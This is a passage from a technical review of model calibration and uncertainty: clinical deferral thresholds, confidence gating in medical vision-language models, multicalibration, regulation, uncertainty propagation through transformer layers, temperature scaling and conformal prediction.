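per patient, which here is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the model's probability and the true rate are on the same side, the miscalibration costs nothing. A model that gives 0.30 to patients whose true rate is 0.60 has a gap more than four times as large, but the clinic still makes the right decision and refers them.

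ECE doesn't measure how much the clinic will lose, because it weights a gap of a given size equally wherever it occurs. This clinic mainly needs accurate probabilities near 0.05, but one with different costs would need them elsewhere. Good calibration over the whole range lets people with different costs rely on the same model.

### Deferring to a person

Many systems can also defer a case to a person. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and Chow's rule assigns each deferral a loss d. In the simplest version, every error has a loss of 1, so the expected loss from answering is one minus the confidence. The system should defer when this exceeds d, which happens when its confidence is below 1 − d. If a deferral has a loss of 0.1, the threshold is 0.9.

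With unequal costs, the system compares the average cost of every option. Suppose a doctor can read a screening patient's images at a cost of 0.38. If p is the patient's probability of disease, sending the patient home costs 19p on average and automatic referral costs 1 − p, so the doctor's reading is cheapest when p is between 0.02 and 0.62. The patients with a true rate of 0.10 then cost 0.38 each, instead of the 0.9 that automatic referral would cost on average. Having the doctor as an option also makes some miscalibration harmless, since a model that predicts 0.03 for these patients still sends them to the doctor. A model that predicts 0.01 sends them home, at an average cost of 1.9 each.

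The rule assumes that d, the loss from a deferral, is known and includes the doctor's own mistakes, which may depend on what the model does. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical vision-language models, cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who knew that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did with no model. If that is typical, d is higher than the error rate of an ordinary reading would suggest, and a system that doesn't account for this will defer too often.

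### When a good ranking is enough

A cost threshold is set outside the model, so the model's probabilities have to be calibrated for the clinic to compare them with it reliably. A fixed quota doesn't require calibration. If specialists have time for 200 of every 1,000 images, the clinic can send them the 200 with the lowest confidence. As with AURC, only the order of the confidences matters, so recalibration that preserves the order does not change which images the clinic sends.

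Calibration is still useful for choosing the quota. If the model is calibrated, the clinic can calculate the expected number of mistakes among the other 800 images by adding up one minus the confidence for each, then decide whether that number is acceptable. A clinic that has set a maximum error rate can instead find a confidence threshold by testing the model on labelled cases. The confidences then don't need to be calibrated, but the labelled cases have to resemble the ones the clinic will see.

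Early work on deferral in medical imaging was mostly about ranking cases by uncertainty. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. It estimated uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Referring cases based on this uncertainty improved diagnostic performance, and dropout captured uncertainty better than simpler alternatives.

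*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) introduced a standard test for the same problem. For each referral rate τ, the system refers the share τ of images with the most uncertain predictions, and the researchers score its performance at that rate. They run the test on familiar images, images from a shifted distribution, and a mixture of the two. A model with reliable uncertainty estimates should refer the unfamiliar images early.

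### Confidence as a gate for vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in text. In *Answer or Defer?* (2026), Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues asked eight of these models whether individual brain MRI slices showed a tumour or gross abnormality. Of the slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. Annotated tumour or treatment-related change was present in 70% of the patients' slices. Each model also had to write a confidence from 0 to 100 next to its answer. A clinician using a chat window would see this stated confidence but not the softmax probability.

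The researchers then used this confidence for selective prediction, accepting the model's answer when its confidence was high enough and deferring the other slices to a clinician. For the glioma patients, they recorded the highest coverage this method reached within each of three error limits. The last column of the table gives the coverage of a simpler rule that ignores confidence. It accepts all the "tumour" answers, all the "no tumour" answers or every answer, whichever keeps the most slices without exceeding the error limit.

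| Model | Gate, 5% errors | Gate, 10% errors | Gate, 20% errors | Ignoring confidence, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0 | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0 | 0 | 57.8% | 0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.2% |

The other four models also kept no slices at the 5% limit, and at most 3.4% at the 20% limit. Because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right, the positive figures are probably too high, and the zeros are strong evidence against the gate. Confidence did help in some cases. Qwen3.6-27B's "tumour" answers were wrong slightly more than 20% of the time overall, and a threshold removed enough mistakes to meet the limit. But for Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B, accepting every "tumour" answer kept more slices than any threshold did.

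Much of the problem is that confidence depended mainly on which answer the model gave. Across patients and healthy volunteers, Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.97 for "tumour" and about 0.91 for "no tumour", and each average was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Among the patients, "tumour" was the more reliable answer, so higher confidence went with higher accuracy. Among the volunteers, every "tumour" answer was wrong, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82. For all eight models, the estimated correlation had opposite signs in the two groups, although it was close to zero for two of them.

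Confidence was also a poor indicator of which cases were difficult. Qwen3.6-27B found the largest lesions almost twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence was barely higher for the largest (0.96 versus 0.95).

The reference labels are open to question because they came from annotations based on several types of scan, and a lesion visible on one type may not be visible on the slice the model received. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues repeated the test on four models, using only large lesions and negative slices well away from any annotation, and again no threshold met the 5% limit. The test also covered only confidence written as text. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite a comparison by Khanmohammadi and colleagues in which token probabilities, and classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, often allowed safer automation than written confidence. The models may therefore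 contain more useful information about their errors than their written confidence conveys.

Text-only models have a related problem. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on 500 medical questions while making the clinical information more uncertain. Accuracy fell without a matching change in confidence, and confident mistakes became substantially more common. In a clinic with a fixed confidence threshold, the system would therefore keep answering cases it should defer.

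### Subgroups, individuals and new hospitals

A model can be calibrated on average and still give the wrong risk for every group of patients. Suppose it predicts 0.04 for 1,000 patients and 40 of them have the disease, so it is perfectly calibrated at that value. Half of the patients belong to a group with a disease rate of 0.01 and half to a group with a rate of 0.07. With its threshold of 0.05, the screening clinic refers none of them. That is right for the low-risk group, but the expected loss for each high-risk patient is 0.07 × 19 = 1.33 without a referral, against 0.93 with one. The ECE is zero because the errors in the two groups cancel.

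Miscalibration can also undermine deferral. According to *OmniMed-Jev*, Lechuga Lopez and colleagues found in 2026 that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions when calibration differs between conditions, even if the overall calibration error looks small.

Multicalibration is a stricter requirement designed for this problem. It asks for calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap, such as women, people over 70 and patients of a particular clinic. Write p(x) for the model's probability for patient x, and let Y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. For every group g and every value v that the model gives, multicalibration requires

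| E[Y | p(x) = v, x in g] − v | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. In practice, developers have to make an exception for combinations of group and value that contain too few patients to measure.

One way to achieve it is to search the data for a group and a predicted value v where the observed rate differs from v by more than α, change those predictions to the observed rate, and repeat. Each step lowers the Brier score on that data by the squared gap times the share of patients whose predictions change, so the process eventually stops. In the example, it would replace 0.04 with 0.01 for one group and 0.07 for the other, and the clinic would refer the second group.

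The method protects only the groups that someone thought to include, and small groups are hard to check. Among 200 patients with a true disease rate of 0.05, about ten have the disease, and the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.015, which is too large to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.04 from one of 0.06.

Dividing patients into finer groups also doesn't produce a single correct probability for one person. A high-risk patient in the example has a 0.04 probability of disease given the model's output alone, 0.07 given the group as well, and perhaps 0.30 after a blood test. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, but each number can accurately describe how often the disease occurs among patients with the same information.

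Moving a model to a new hospital can break its calibration even if the model works just as well there. Suppose it was calibrated where 2% of patients had the disease, and the new hospital's rate is 7%. If sick patients look the same to the model in both places, and healthy patients do too, the odds of disease at any given output grow by a factor of

(0.07/0.93) / (0.02/0.98) ≈ 3.7

An output of 0.03 then corresponds to a true rate of about 0.10. A model that was perfectly calibrated at its original hospital could therefore make the harmful error in the screening example.

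Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated the same effect for the brain scans. When 70% of slices contain a lesion, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers are wrong. If only 10% contained one and the model's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 81% would be wrong. A hospital that knows its disease rate can correct for this with the formula above. If its scanners or its patients' forms of the disease differ from those in the original data, the formula no longer applies, and staff need labelled local cases to find out how far off the probabilities are.

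### What EU law and the FDA require

The EU AI Act requires information about accuracy, but its main articles on the subject do not mention calibration. Under Article 13 (European Commission, *Article 13* page, text as of 27 July 2026), providers of high-risk systems must give the organisations that use them instructions that include the expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups. The system must also be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

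Under Article 15, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, in a version from before the 2026 amendments, repeats that providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 uses the words calibration, confidence or uncertainty. *OmniMed-Jev* cites the Act among its sources for the claim that regulators expect developers to describe calibrated uncertainty and deferral for each case, but these two articles don't require this. Article 13 could reasonably be read as covering calibration indirectly, since a clinic can't properly interpret an output of 0.03 without knowing how often patients with that score are ill. A provider could also read it as requiring only accuracy figures.

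These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that medical devices are in the second category and that the 2026 amendments postponed their date by a year. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a separate Commission proposal would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to AI-enabled medical devices.

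The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that companies seeking to market AI-enabled medical devices include "an explanation of any calibration of the model output" when they describe how they developed a model. This recommendation asks companies to explain any correction they made, but not to show that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

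The draft also recommends reporting results for important subgroups and confidence intervals for all performance estimates. A confidence interval shows how precisely a study measured a quantity such as average sensitivity, so a doctor can't use it to judge how likely the model is to be right about a particular patient. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. The agency had put the final version on its secondary list for fiscal year 2026, for guidance it intended to publish "as resources permit".

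## Why a standard block passes on no uncertainty

A clinic that acts on a model's confidence sees a single number, computed after the last block. That number can reflect uncertainty from earlier blocks only if the uncertainty enters the computation and passes through every later block. In a standard transformer it never enters, and even if it did, most of the operations in a block would make it hard to carry exactly.

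### What propagation requires

Propagating uncertainty requires a source of uncertainty, a distribution over the features at each layer, and a rule that turns each layer's distribution into the next layer's.

Uncertainty can come from the input, the weights or the function that a layer computes. A camera with known noise in each pixel gives a distribution over images instead of one image. If many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, there is a distribution over weights. A modeller can also treat a layer's function as unknown and describe it with a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a variance for the function's value at every input. These sources cover different risks. For example, a sharp photograph of an animal that never appeared in the training data has little input noise, but networks with different plausible weights may classify it differently.

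Work on epistemic uncertainty often starts from the weights. Write θ for all the weights and D for the training data. The weight posterior p(θ | D) is a probability distribution over the weights given those data. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, give the standard Bayesian prediction for an input x, which averages over this posterior:

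p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

A standard transformer instead uses one setting θ̂, the one that training ended with:

p(y | x, D) ≈ p(y | x, θ̂)

This would be exact only if the posterior put all its probability on θ̂.

The difference can be large. Suppose a yes-or-no model has a single weight w and gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−wx)), and the posterior for w is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. For x = 3, the mean weight gives a probability of 0.95, while the integral gives 0.81. For x = 10, the mean weight gives 0.99995. The integral cannot exceed 0.84 for positive x, because w is negative with probability 0.16, and a negative w favours "no".

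With random weights, the features at every layer are random too, even for a fixed input. Let u_ℓ be the features after layer ℓ. If the weights of different layers are independent, the distribution can move up one layer at a time:

p(u_{ℓ+1} | x) = ∫ p(u_{ℓ+1} | u_ℓ) p(u_ℓ | x) du_ℓ

Dao and colleagues say that transformers lack a "principled" mechanism for passing on uncertainty. The word "principled" matters because anyone can attach a made-up variance to a feature. A method can reasonably be called principled if its variances follow from a stated probability model and it is consistent when layers are composed, so that carrying a distribution through two layers in turn gives the same result as carrying it through both at once. An approximation that is not fully consistent in this way can still be useful, since researchers can measure its error against the model it approximates.

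Combining layers can give the wrong uncertainty even when each layer's distribution is correct on its own. Suppose a network computes w₂w₁x, and the data establish only that w₂w₁ = 1. The posterior might give equal probability to w₁ = 2 with w₂ = 0.5 and to w₁ = 0.5 with w₂ = 2. The output is x either way, so it has no uncertainty. A method that treats the layers as independent also pairs 2 with 2 and 0.5 with 0.5, so half the time its output is 4x or 0.25x.

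### Where exact computation fails

Uncertainty is easy to calculate through a linear layer, y = Wu + b. If the layer's weights are fixed and u has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then y has mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. A covariance matrix holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. These formulas are true for any input distribution with a finite covariance, and a Gaussian input gives a Gaussian output.

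Random weights complicate the calculation. The product of a Gaussian weight and a Gaussian feature is not Gaussian. Every token also passes through the same weights, so an error in one weight shifts the outputs for many tokens together, making them correlated even if the inputs were independent.

The next difficulty is the MLP's nonlinear activation function, g. If its input is u, the mean of g(u) is generally not g of the mean of u. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If u is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, ReLU of the mean is 0, but the mean of ReLU(u) is 0.40. For GELU, a smoother function that many transformers use, the two values are 0 and 0.28. A forward pass that applies g to the mean therefore gets the mean feature wrong and omits its variance.

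Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derived exact formulas for the means and covariances after one layer with ReLU, GELU or several other activation functions, assuming a Gaussian input. The next layer's input is no longer Gaussian. In the ReLU example, half of the outputs are exactly zero.

Kuang and Lin show how much this can matter with a unit that outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1. The next unit switches on only if its input exceeds 3, which never happens. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability 0.023, so a method that replaces the first unit's output with this Gaussian adds uncertainty that the network does not have. Multiplying the second unit's output by a large enough weight makes the error arbitrarily large. Computing a network's exact output distribution is NP-hard,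 so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network.

Attention is harder still. The score for how much token t attends to token s is

eₜₛ = uₜW_Q W_Kᵀuₛᵀ / √d_k

where uₜ and uₛ are the two tokens' feature vectors, W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, and d_k is the length of a query. The score is quadratic in the features, so doubling all of them quadruples it. Its mean also depends on their covariances. A feature with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by itself, has mean 1, whereas multiplying the means gives 0.

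The scores then go through softmax, so when one attention weight increases, the total of the others must decrease. Finally, these weights multiply values computed from the same uncertain features. Suppose a token attends to two others with known values of 1 and −1, and the difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. At the mean difference, each token gets a weight of 0.5 and the output is 0. But in most draws, one token gets more than 85% of the weight, and the variance of the output is about 0.63, whereas holding the weights fixed at 0.5 gives a variance of 0.

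Kuang and Lin's exact formulas do not cover softmax or attention, which they say still appears to be an open problem. Approximate methods often hold the attention weights fixed and pass on only the uncertainty in the values.

Layer normalization divides a vector by a random quantity, the standard deviation of its entries. Without the learned scale and shift, it turns the vector (a, b) into (1, −1) if a is larger and (−1, 1) if b is larger. If a − b is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, these outcomes have probabilities 0.84 and 0.16. Normalizing the mean vector gives only the first outcome, (1, −1), and leaves out the second.

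*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) states that with more entries, the outputs still lie on an ellipsoid. The output for a Gaussian input is therefore not an ordinary Gaussian, which would spread beyond that surface. In a vector of 768 entries with independent noise, the denominator varies little between draws, but the noise still makes it larger. If the entries of the mean vector have a variance of 1 and noise adds another 1, the denominator grows by about 41%, which shrinks the mean output by about 29%.

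A skip connection looks simple because it only adds two terms, but both depend on the same features. For a feature u and a branch f(u), the variance of the sum is

Var(u + f(u)) = Var(u) + Var(f(u)) + 2 Cov(u, f(u))

Suppose u has variance 1 and f(u) = 0.5u. The sum u + f(u) is 1.5u, which has variance 2.25. Assuming that the two terms are independent drops the covariance and gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If f(u) is −0.5u instead, the true variance is 0.25, but the independence assumption still gives 1.25.

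Independence can be a good assumption for untrained networks. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) averages over random initial weights and adds the two contributions as if they were independent. In the example, a branch that is equally likely to be 0.5u or −0.5u gives variances of 2.25 and 0.25, which average to 1.25. A trained transformer has one particular branch, so the covariance does not average out.

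### The cost of keeping correlations

Storing every covariance would avoid these independence assumptions, but it takes an impractical amount of memory. For example, ViT-Base, a widely used vision transformer, divides an image into 196 patches and represents each with 768 numbers, so one layer has 196 × 768 = 150,528 activations. Their joint covariance matrix has 150,528² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries. At four bytes per number, the matrix takes up roughly 90 GB, compared with 0.6 MB for the activations.

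The matrix is symmetric, so storing each pair once reduces this to 45 GB, but that is still for one layer and one image. The hidden layer of the MLP is four times as wide, so its full matrix would need about 1.45 TB. Carrying the full covariance through a linear layer of width 768 is also slow, because it takes about 300,000 times as many multiplications as carrying the activations.

Keeping only the covariances within each token reduces the number of entries to 196 × 768² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸, or about 0.46 GB, which is manageable for one layer but still 768 times the memory of the activations. Wieczorek and colleagues put the increase at a factor of 10³ to 10⁵, depending on whether a method also keeps covariances between tokens, and they keep only the variances. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, also rule out full covariances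 for transformers. They considered low-rank approximations, which summarise a covariance matrix with a few shared directions of variation. With too few directions, variances still grew excessively with depth, but using enough to prevent this made the calculation intractable again.

Storing only the variances roughly doubles the memory for activations, but it can give badly wrong answers. Suppose attention averages the values of all 196 tokens equally, and an error in the shared value weights shifts each of them by the same random amount, with variance 1. The average shifts by that amount too, so its variance is also 1. A method that treats the shifts as independent gets 1/196 ≈ 0.005. Kuang and Lin use a similar network to show that this kind of error can grow without limit as the number of averaged units increases. Assuming independence makes the variance far too small here but too large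 for the skip connection with a branch of −0.5u, so multiplying all the variances by one constant can't correct both.

### Why training does not supply the mechanism

The standard training loss depends only on the final probabilities, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, whether or not their middle layers represent uncertainty correctly. Training can produce features that help the model lower its confidence, such as GPT-2's entropy neurons, but the loss has no separate target for a feature's variance.

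Training can also remove uncertainty that a developer adds. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the final scores, so adding noise without changing their mean can't lower the average loss. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" and the model's score for it is 2, which gives a loss of log(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.13. Noise that moves the score to 0 or 4 with equal probability raises the average loss to about 0.36. If training also controls the size of the noise, it therefore tends to shrink it toward zero. Variational training, which learns a distribution over weights, counters this with a penalty for moving too far from a prior distribution chosen in advance.

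Most pre-training includes no such term and delivers one set of weights. Someone who downloads the model gets no record of the other settings that would have fitted the data about as well. Bayes' rule defines their probabilities,

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

but the integral in the denominator runs over every weight in the model, about 86 million for ViT-Base. It has no closed form, and a grid with just two values per weight would have 2 to the power of 86 million points.

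A Gaussian approximation avoids that integral, but a full covariance matrix for the weights of ViT-Base would have about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up roughly 30 petabytes. Practical methods usually keep a variance for each weight and drop most or all of the covariances. Wieczorek and colleagues report that recent variational optimizers can learn such an approximation with about as much computation as ordinary training. A developer can therefore get a source of uncertainty by training differently, but a model trained in the standard way doesn't come with one.

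Another approach is to put the uncertainty in the functions instead of the weights. This requires a prior over functions, which specifies how quickly a layer's output is likely to change with its input. A Gaussian process is a natural candidate for attention, because its mean has a similar form to attention's weighted average of values. Dao and colleagues argue that it is unclear how to choose and learn a prior for the MLP and its layer normalization without risking a bad one. A bad prior gives bad variances even if the later calculations are exact. For instance, a prior under which the function is likely to change very slowly will give small variances far from the training data, where the model may make its worst mistakes.

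### Whether deterministic layers stop uncertainty

Dao and colleagues argue that a standard transformer has no mechanism for passing on uncertainty because it uses point estimates, or single values, for its weights and features. They also criticise methods that make only attention probabilistic. In these methods, each attention layer gives a Gaussian distribution over its output, but the MLP and layer normalization remain deterministic, so the stack alternates between random and deterministic segments. They say that treating the MLP segment as a deterministic transition "collapses the uncertainty structure" and disrupts propagation.

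Taken literally, this is wrong. Let Z be the random features that enter a deterministic segment and X′ = g(Z) the features that leave it. The law of total variance gives

Var(X′) = E[Var(X′ | Z)] + Var(E[X′ | Z])

The first term is zero because g adds no randomness. The second is the variance of g(Z), which is the uncertainty from below after g has transformed it. If Z is 1 or 3 with equal probability and g doubles its input, then X′ is 2 or 6, and the variance rises from 1 to 4. A deterministic function doesn't have to remove uncertainty, though it can do so by giving different inputs the same output, as ReLU does with negative numbers.

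Sampling can carry uncertainty through an unmodified transformer. A researcher can make 100 copies of a photograph, add different camera noise to each, and run the model on all of them. The spread of the outputs reflects the input noise. Because each run goes through the whole network, sampling preserves the correlations between features and across skip connections. SGPA, a method with probabilistic attention, also relies on sampling. It draws a value from each attention layer's distribution, and the next operation can process that value like any other.

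A standard transformer could therefore pass on uncertainty in principle, but it lacks a source of uncertainty and a tractable rule for passing it on without many repeated runs. With one input and one set of weights, the distribution at every layer is a single point, which the blocks pass on correctly.

Dao and colleagues' solution supports this narrower diagnosis. They regroup the operations so that each step ends with attention and the MLP that used to end a block starts the next step. As they point out, this doesn't change the model's computation. The same deterministic MLP still processes the same random features.

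With the regrouping, the output of each step is Gaussian given the features at its start, and the method can calculate its mean and covariance. If the step ended with the MLP, its output would be a Gaussian transformed by a nonlinear function, which is a valid distribution but generally has no simple formula. The Gaussian form makes it easier to train another model to reproduce the steps.

That form depends on knowing the starting features. Dao and colleagues say that the skip connection only shifts the mean, which is true when the starting features are fixed. If they are uncertain, the skip connection also carries their variance, and the distribution over all possible starting features is generally not Gaussian.

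Their objection to treating blocks separately is stronger. They argue that separate Gaussian processes ignore correlations between blocks that pre-training established, and the example with w₂w₁ = 1 shows how this can create uncertainty where there should be none. As evidence, they report that the correlation between first-layer and later-layer features falls quickly in a model with a separate Gaussian process in every attention layer, but stays high in their method. This is consistent with blocks adding independent noise that later layers pass on, so it doesn't show that the MLPs stop uncertainty from passing through.

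Bergna and colleagues show that uncertainty can be passed through frozen, deterministic layers. Their method runs training data through a pre-trained network and records the inputs to selected activation functions. It then replaces each of those functions with a Gaussian process whose mean is the original function and whose variance is small near the recorded inputs and grows with distance from them. The method uses formulas to carry this variance through the remaining layers, whose weights stay fixed. The network's original point predictions do not change.

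This gives an ordinary pre-trained network a source of uncertainty and a workable but approximate rule for passing it on. The rule treats neurons as independent, so it fails the composition condition when their errors are correlated. The source also relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are more uncertain. Once the Gaussian process's measure of similarity is fixed, the variance depends on how close an input is to the recorded ones, not on whether the network answered those correctly. A large variance therefore indicates unusual activations, and researchers have to test separately whether it also indicates likely mistakes.

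## Correcting only the output

The remedies that need the least compute keep the transformer's layers as they are and change only how its final scores or features become a confidence. None of them passes a distribution from block to block, so any calibration they achieve doesn't depend on uncertainty propagation. They are also the baseline that methods needing more compute have to beat.

### Temperature scaling

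To apply temperature scaling, a developer freezes the model, runs it on labelled examples held out from training and records the scores. The developer then searches for the positive number T that gives the lowest NLL on those examples with

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

From then on, the model divides the scores for every new input by the same T, which lowers confidence if T is above 1 and raises it if T is below 1.

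Suppose a yes-or-no model scores its answer 3 points above the other on every held-out question, which gives a confidence of 0.95, but only 80% of its answers are right. The NLL is lowest when the confidence is 0.80, so the best temperature T satisfies 3/T = log 4, which makes T about 2.2. But a single temperature can't correct every error. If the gap is 3 points on half the questions (80% right) and 1 point on the other half (75% right), the confidences before scaling are 0.95 and 0.73. The best temperature is about 1.8, which changes them to 0.84 and 0.63. The first group is now much closer to its accuracy, but the second, which was almost perfectly calibrated, is underconfident by 0.12.

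Dividing all the scores by a positive temperature T never changes which one is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two scores. A larger gap means a higher confidence at every temperature, so the ranking of inputs by confidence stays the same, and so does AURC.

With three or more classes, the ranking can change:

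| Scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −20) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The first input has one class close behind the top class, while the second has two that are further behind. A higher temperature gives all the lower classes more weight, and the two in the second input together gain more than the one in the first. A system that can defer only one of these inputs would defer the first at T = 1 and the second at T = 2.

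Temperature scaling often works well on familiar data. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), four convolutional networks trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 3.5% to 4.6% before scaling and 1.1% to 1.8% after it. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) fitted temperatures for six ImageNet classifiers. The ECE of a vision transformer fell from 3.8% to 2.1%, and that of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, fell from 9.4% to 1.6%. The ECE of Swin, another transformer, barely improved.

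More flexible corrections did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet. One was isotonic regression, which replaces the single temperature with a step function that never decreases. On four medical image sets, however, temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods. This may be partly because one of those sets has only 780 images, and a flexible curve can easily overfit so few labels.

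When a language model generates text, temperature also controls how randomly it picks each token. Baldelli and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.5 to 5 in their random-number experiments. This could flatten or sharpen the model's existing preferences, but it couldn't move low-ranked outputs up the ranking. For most models, the share of valid answers collapsed at temperatures above 1.5. Even choosing the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results did not work as well as fine-tuning.

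### When the data change

A developer fits T on one set of data, and it stays the same when the data change. Hekler and colleagues tested their ImageNet temperatures on images with added fog, blur, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. For EVA, a vision transformer, scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points at the two highest levels, compared with no correction.

The direction of each model's original error explains much of this. EVA, ConvNeXt and BEiT were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, so temperature scaling raised their confidence. Corrupting the images lowers accuracy faster than confidence. At first this offset the unscaled models' underconfidence, and their ECE fell as the images got worse. Scaling had already removed the underconfidence, so the same corruption made the scaled models overconfident. The older ResNet and vision transformer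 started out overconfident, and scaling still helped them on two sets of real photographs that differ from the original data, though less on the harder set.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that temperature scaling had almost no benefit under shift. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 frozen image encoders for four sets of satellite and aerial images, and fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per set. They then added simulated cloud. At the middle severity, the average ECE of encoders pre-trained on Earth imagery was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it. For general-purpose encoders, it was 0.241 without scaling and 0.251 with it. The classifiers had an ECE of only about 0.036 on clean images, so the fitting data contained little error to correct.

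Having these models defer on the tenth of images where they were least confident improved accuracy on clean data, but the gain shrank toward zero as the corruption got worse, because the models were confident in many of their wrong answers.

Changing more than one number can improve calibration. Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, froze the feature layers of a trained network and trained new classification layers on the same data, in place of the old ones. The table gives the ECE in per cent for wide residual networks, first on familiar data and then on corrupted images (rotated images for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers).

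| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | New classification layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 → 20.3 | 4.4 → 16.5 | 2.2 → 11.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.7 → 40.5 | 15.2 → 29.6 | 7.1 → 17.4 |
| SVHN | 3.5 → 47.1 | 1.9 → 37.5 | 0.4 → 31.0 |

Here the temperature partly carries over, because the networks are overconfident on both kinds of data. But temperature scaling removed only a quarter of the calibration error on familiar data for CIFAR-10, much less than in the 2025 comparison. This baseline may therefore be weak, and the advantage of the new layers may be exaggerated. The new layers also made the networks slightly worse at recognising images from entirely different data sets.

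If developers know how the data have changed, they can refit the temperature. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input doesn't. Developers can therefore refit on the held-out examples, weighting each by how much more or less common such inputs are in the new setting. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that this works only if the old data cover the new inputs. For example, if none of the held-out images contain clouds, reweighting them can't show how accurate the model is on cloudy images.

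*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) fits a temperature without new labels. It adjusts the confidence of image-text models such as CLIP until their predictions on the new images resemble those of a second classifier. That classifier is typically somewhat overconfident under distribution shift, so the corrected model may be overconfident too.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

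Temperature scaling offers no guarantee for new inputs. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, guarantees how often a set of answers will contain the right one. Suppose a developer has 99 held-out examples and wants sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. For each example, the developer computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class, then takes the 90th smallest of these values, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that value is 0.85, the set for a new input contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An input with probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05 gets one answer, while one with 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12 gets two.

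The guarantee requires the new example and the 99 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new example's value is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. With probability 0.90 (or slightly more if there are ties), it is among the lowest 90, and in those cases the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated or inaccurate, though an inaccurate model produces larger sets.

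The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over inputs and possible held-out samples, so coverage can be much lower for some inputs. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are easy cases, whose sets always contain the right diagnosis, and 20% are hard cases, whose sets contain it half the time. Average coverage is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the share of hard cases rises to 60%, average coverage falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Even when average coverage is 90%, the error rate among single-answer sets can exceed 10%. If half of all sets contain one answer and every miss occurs there, 20% of those answers are wrong.

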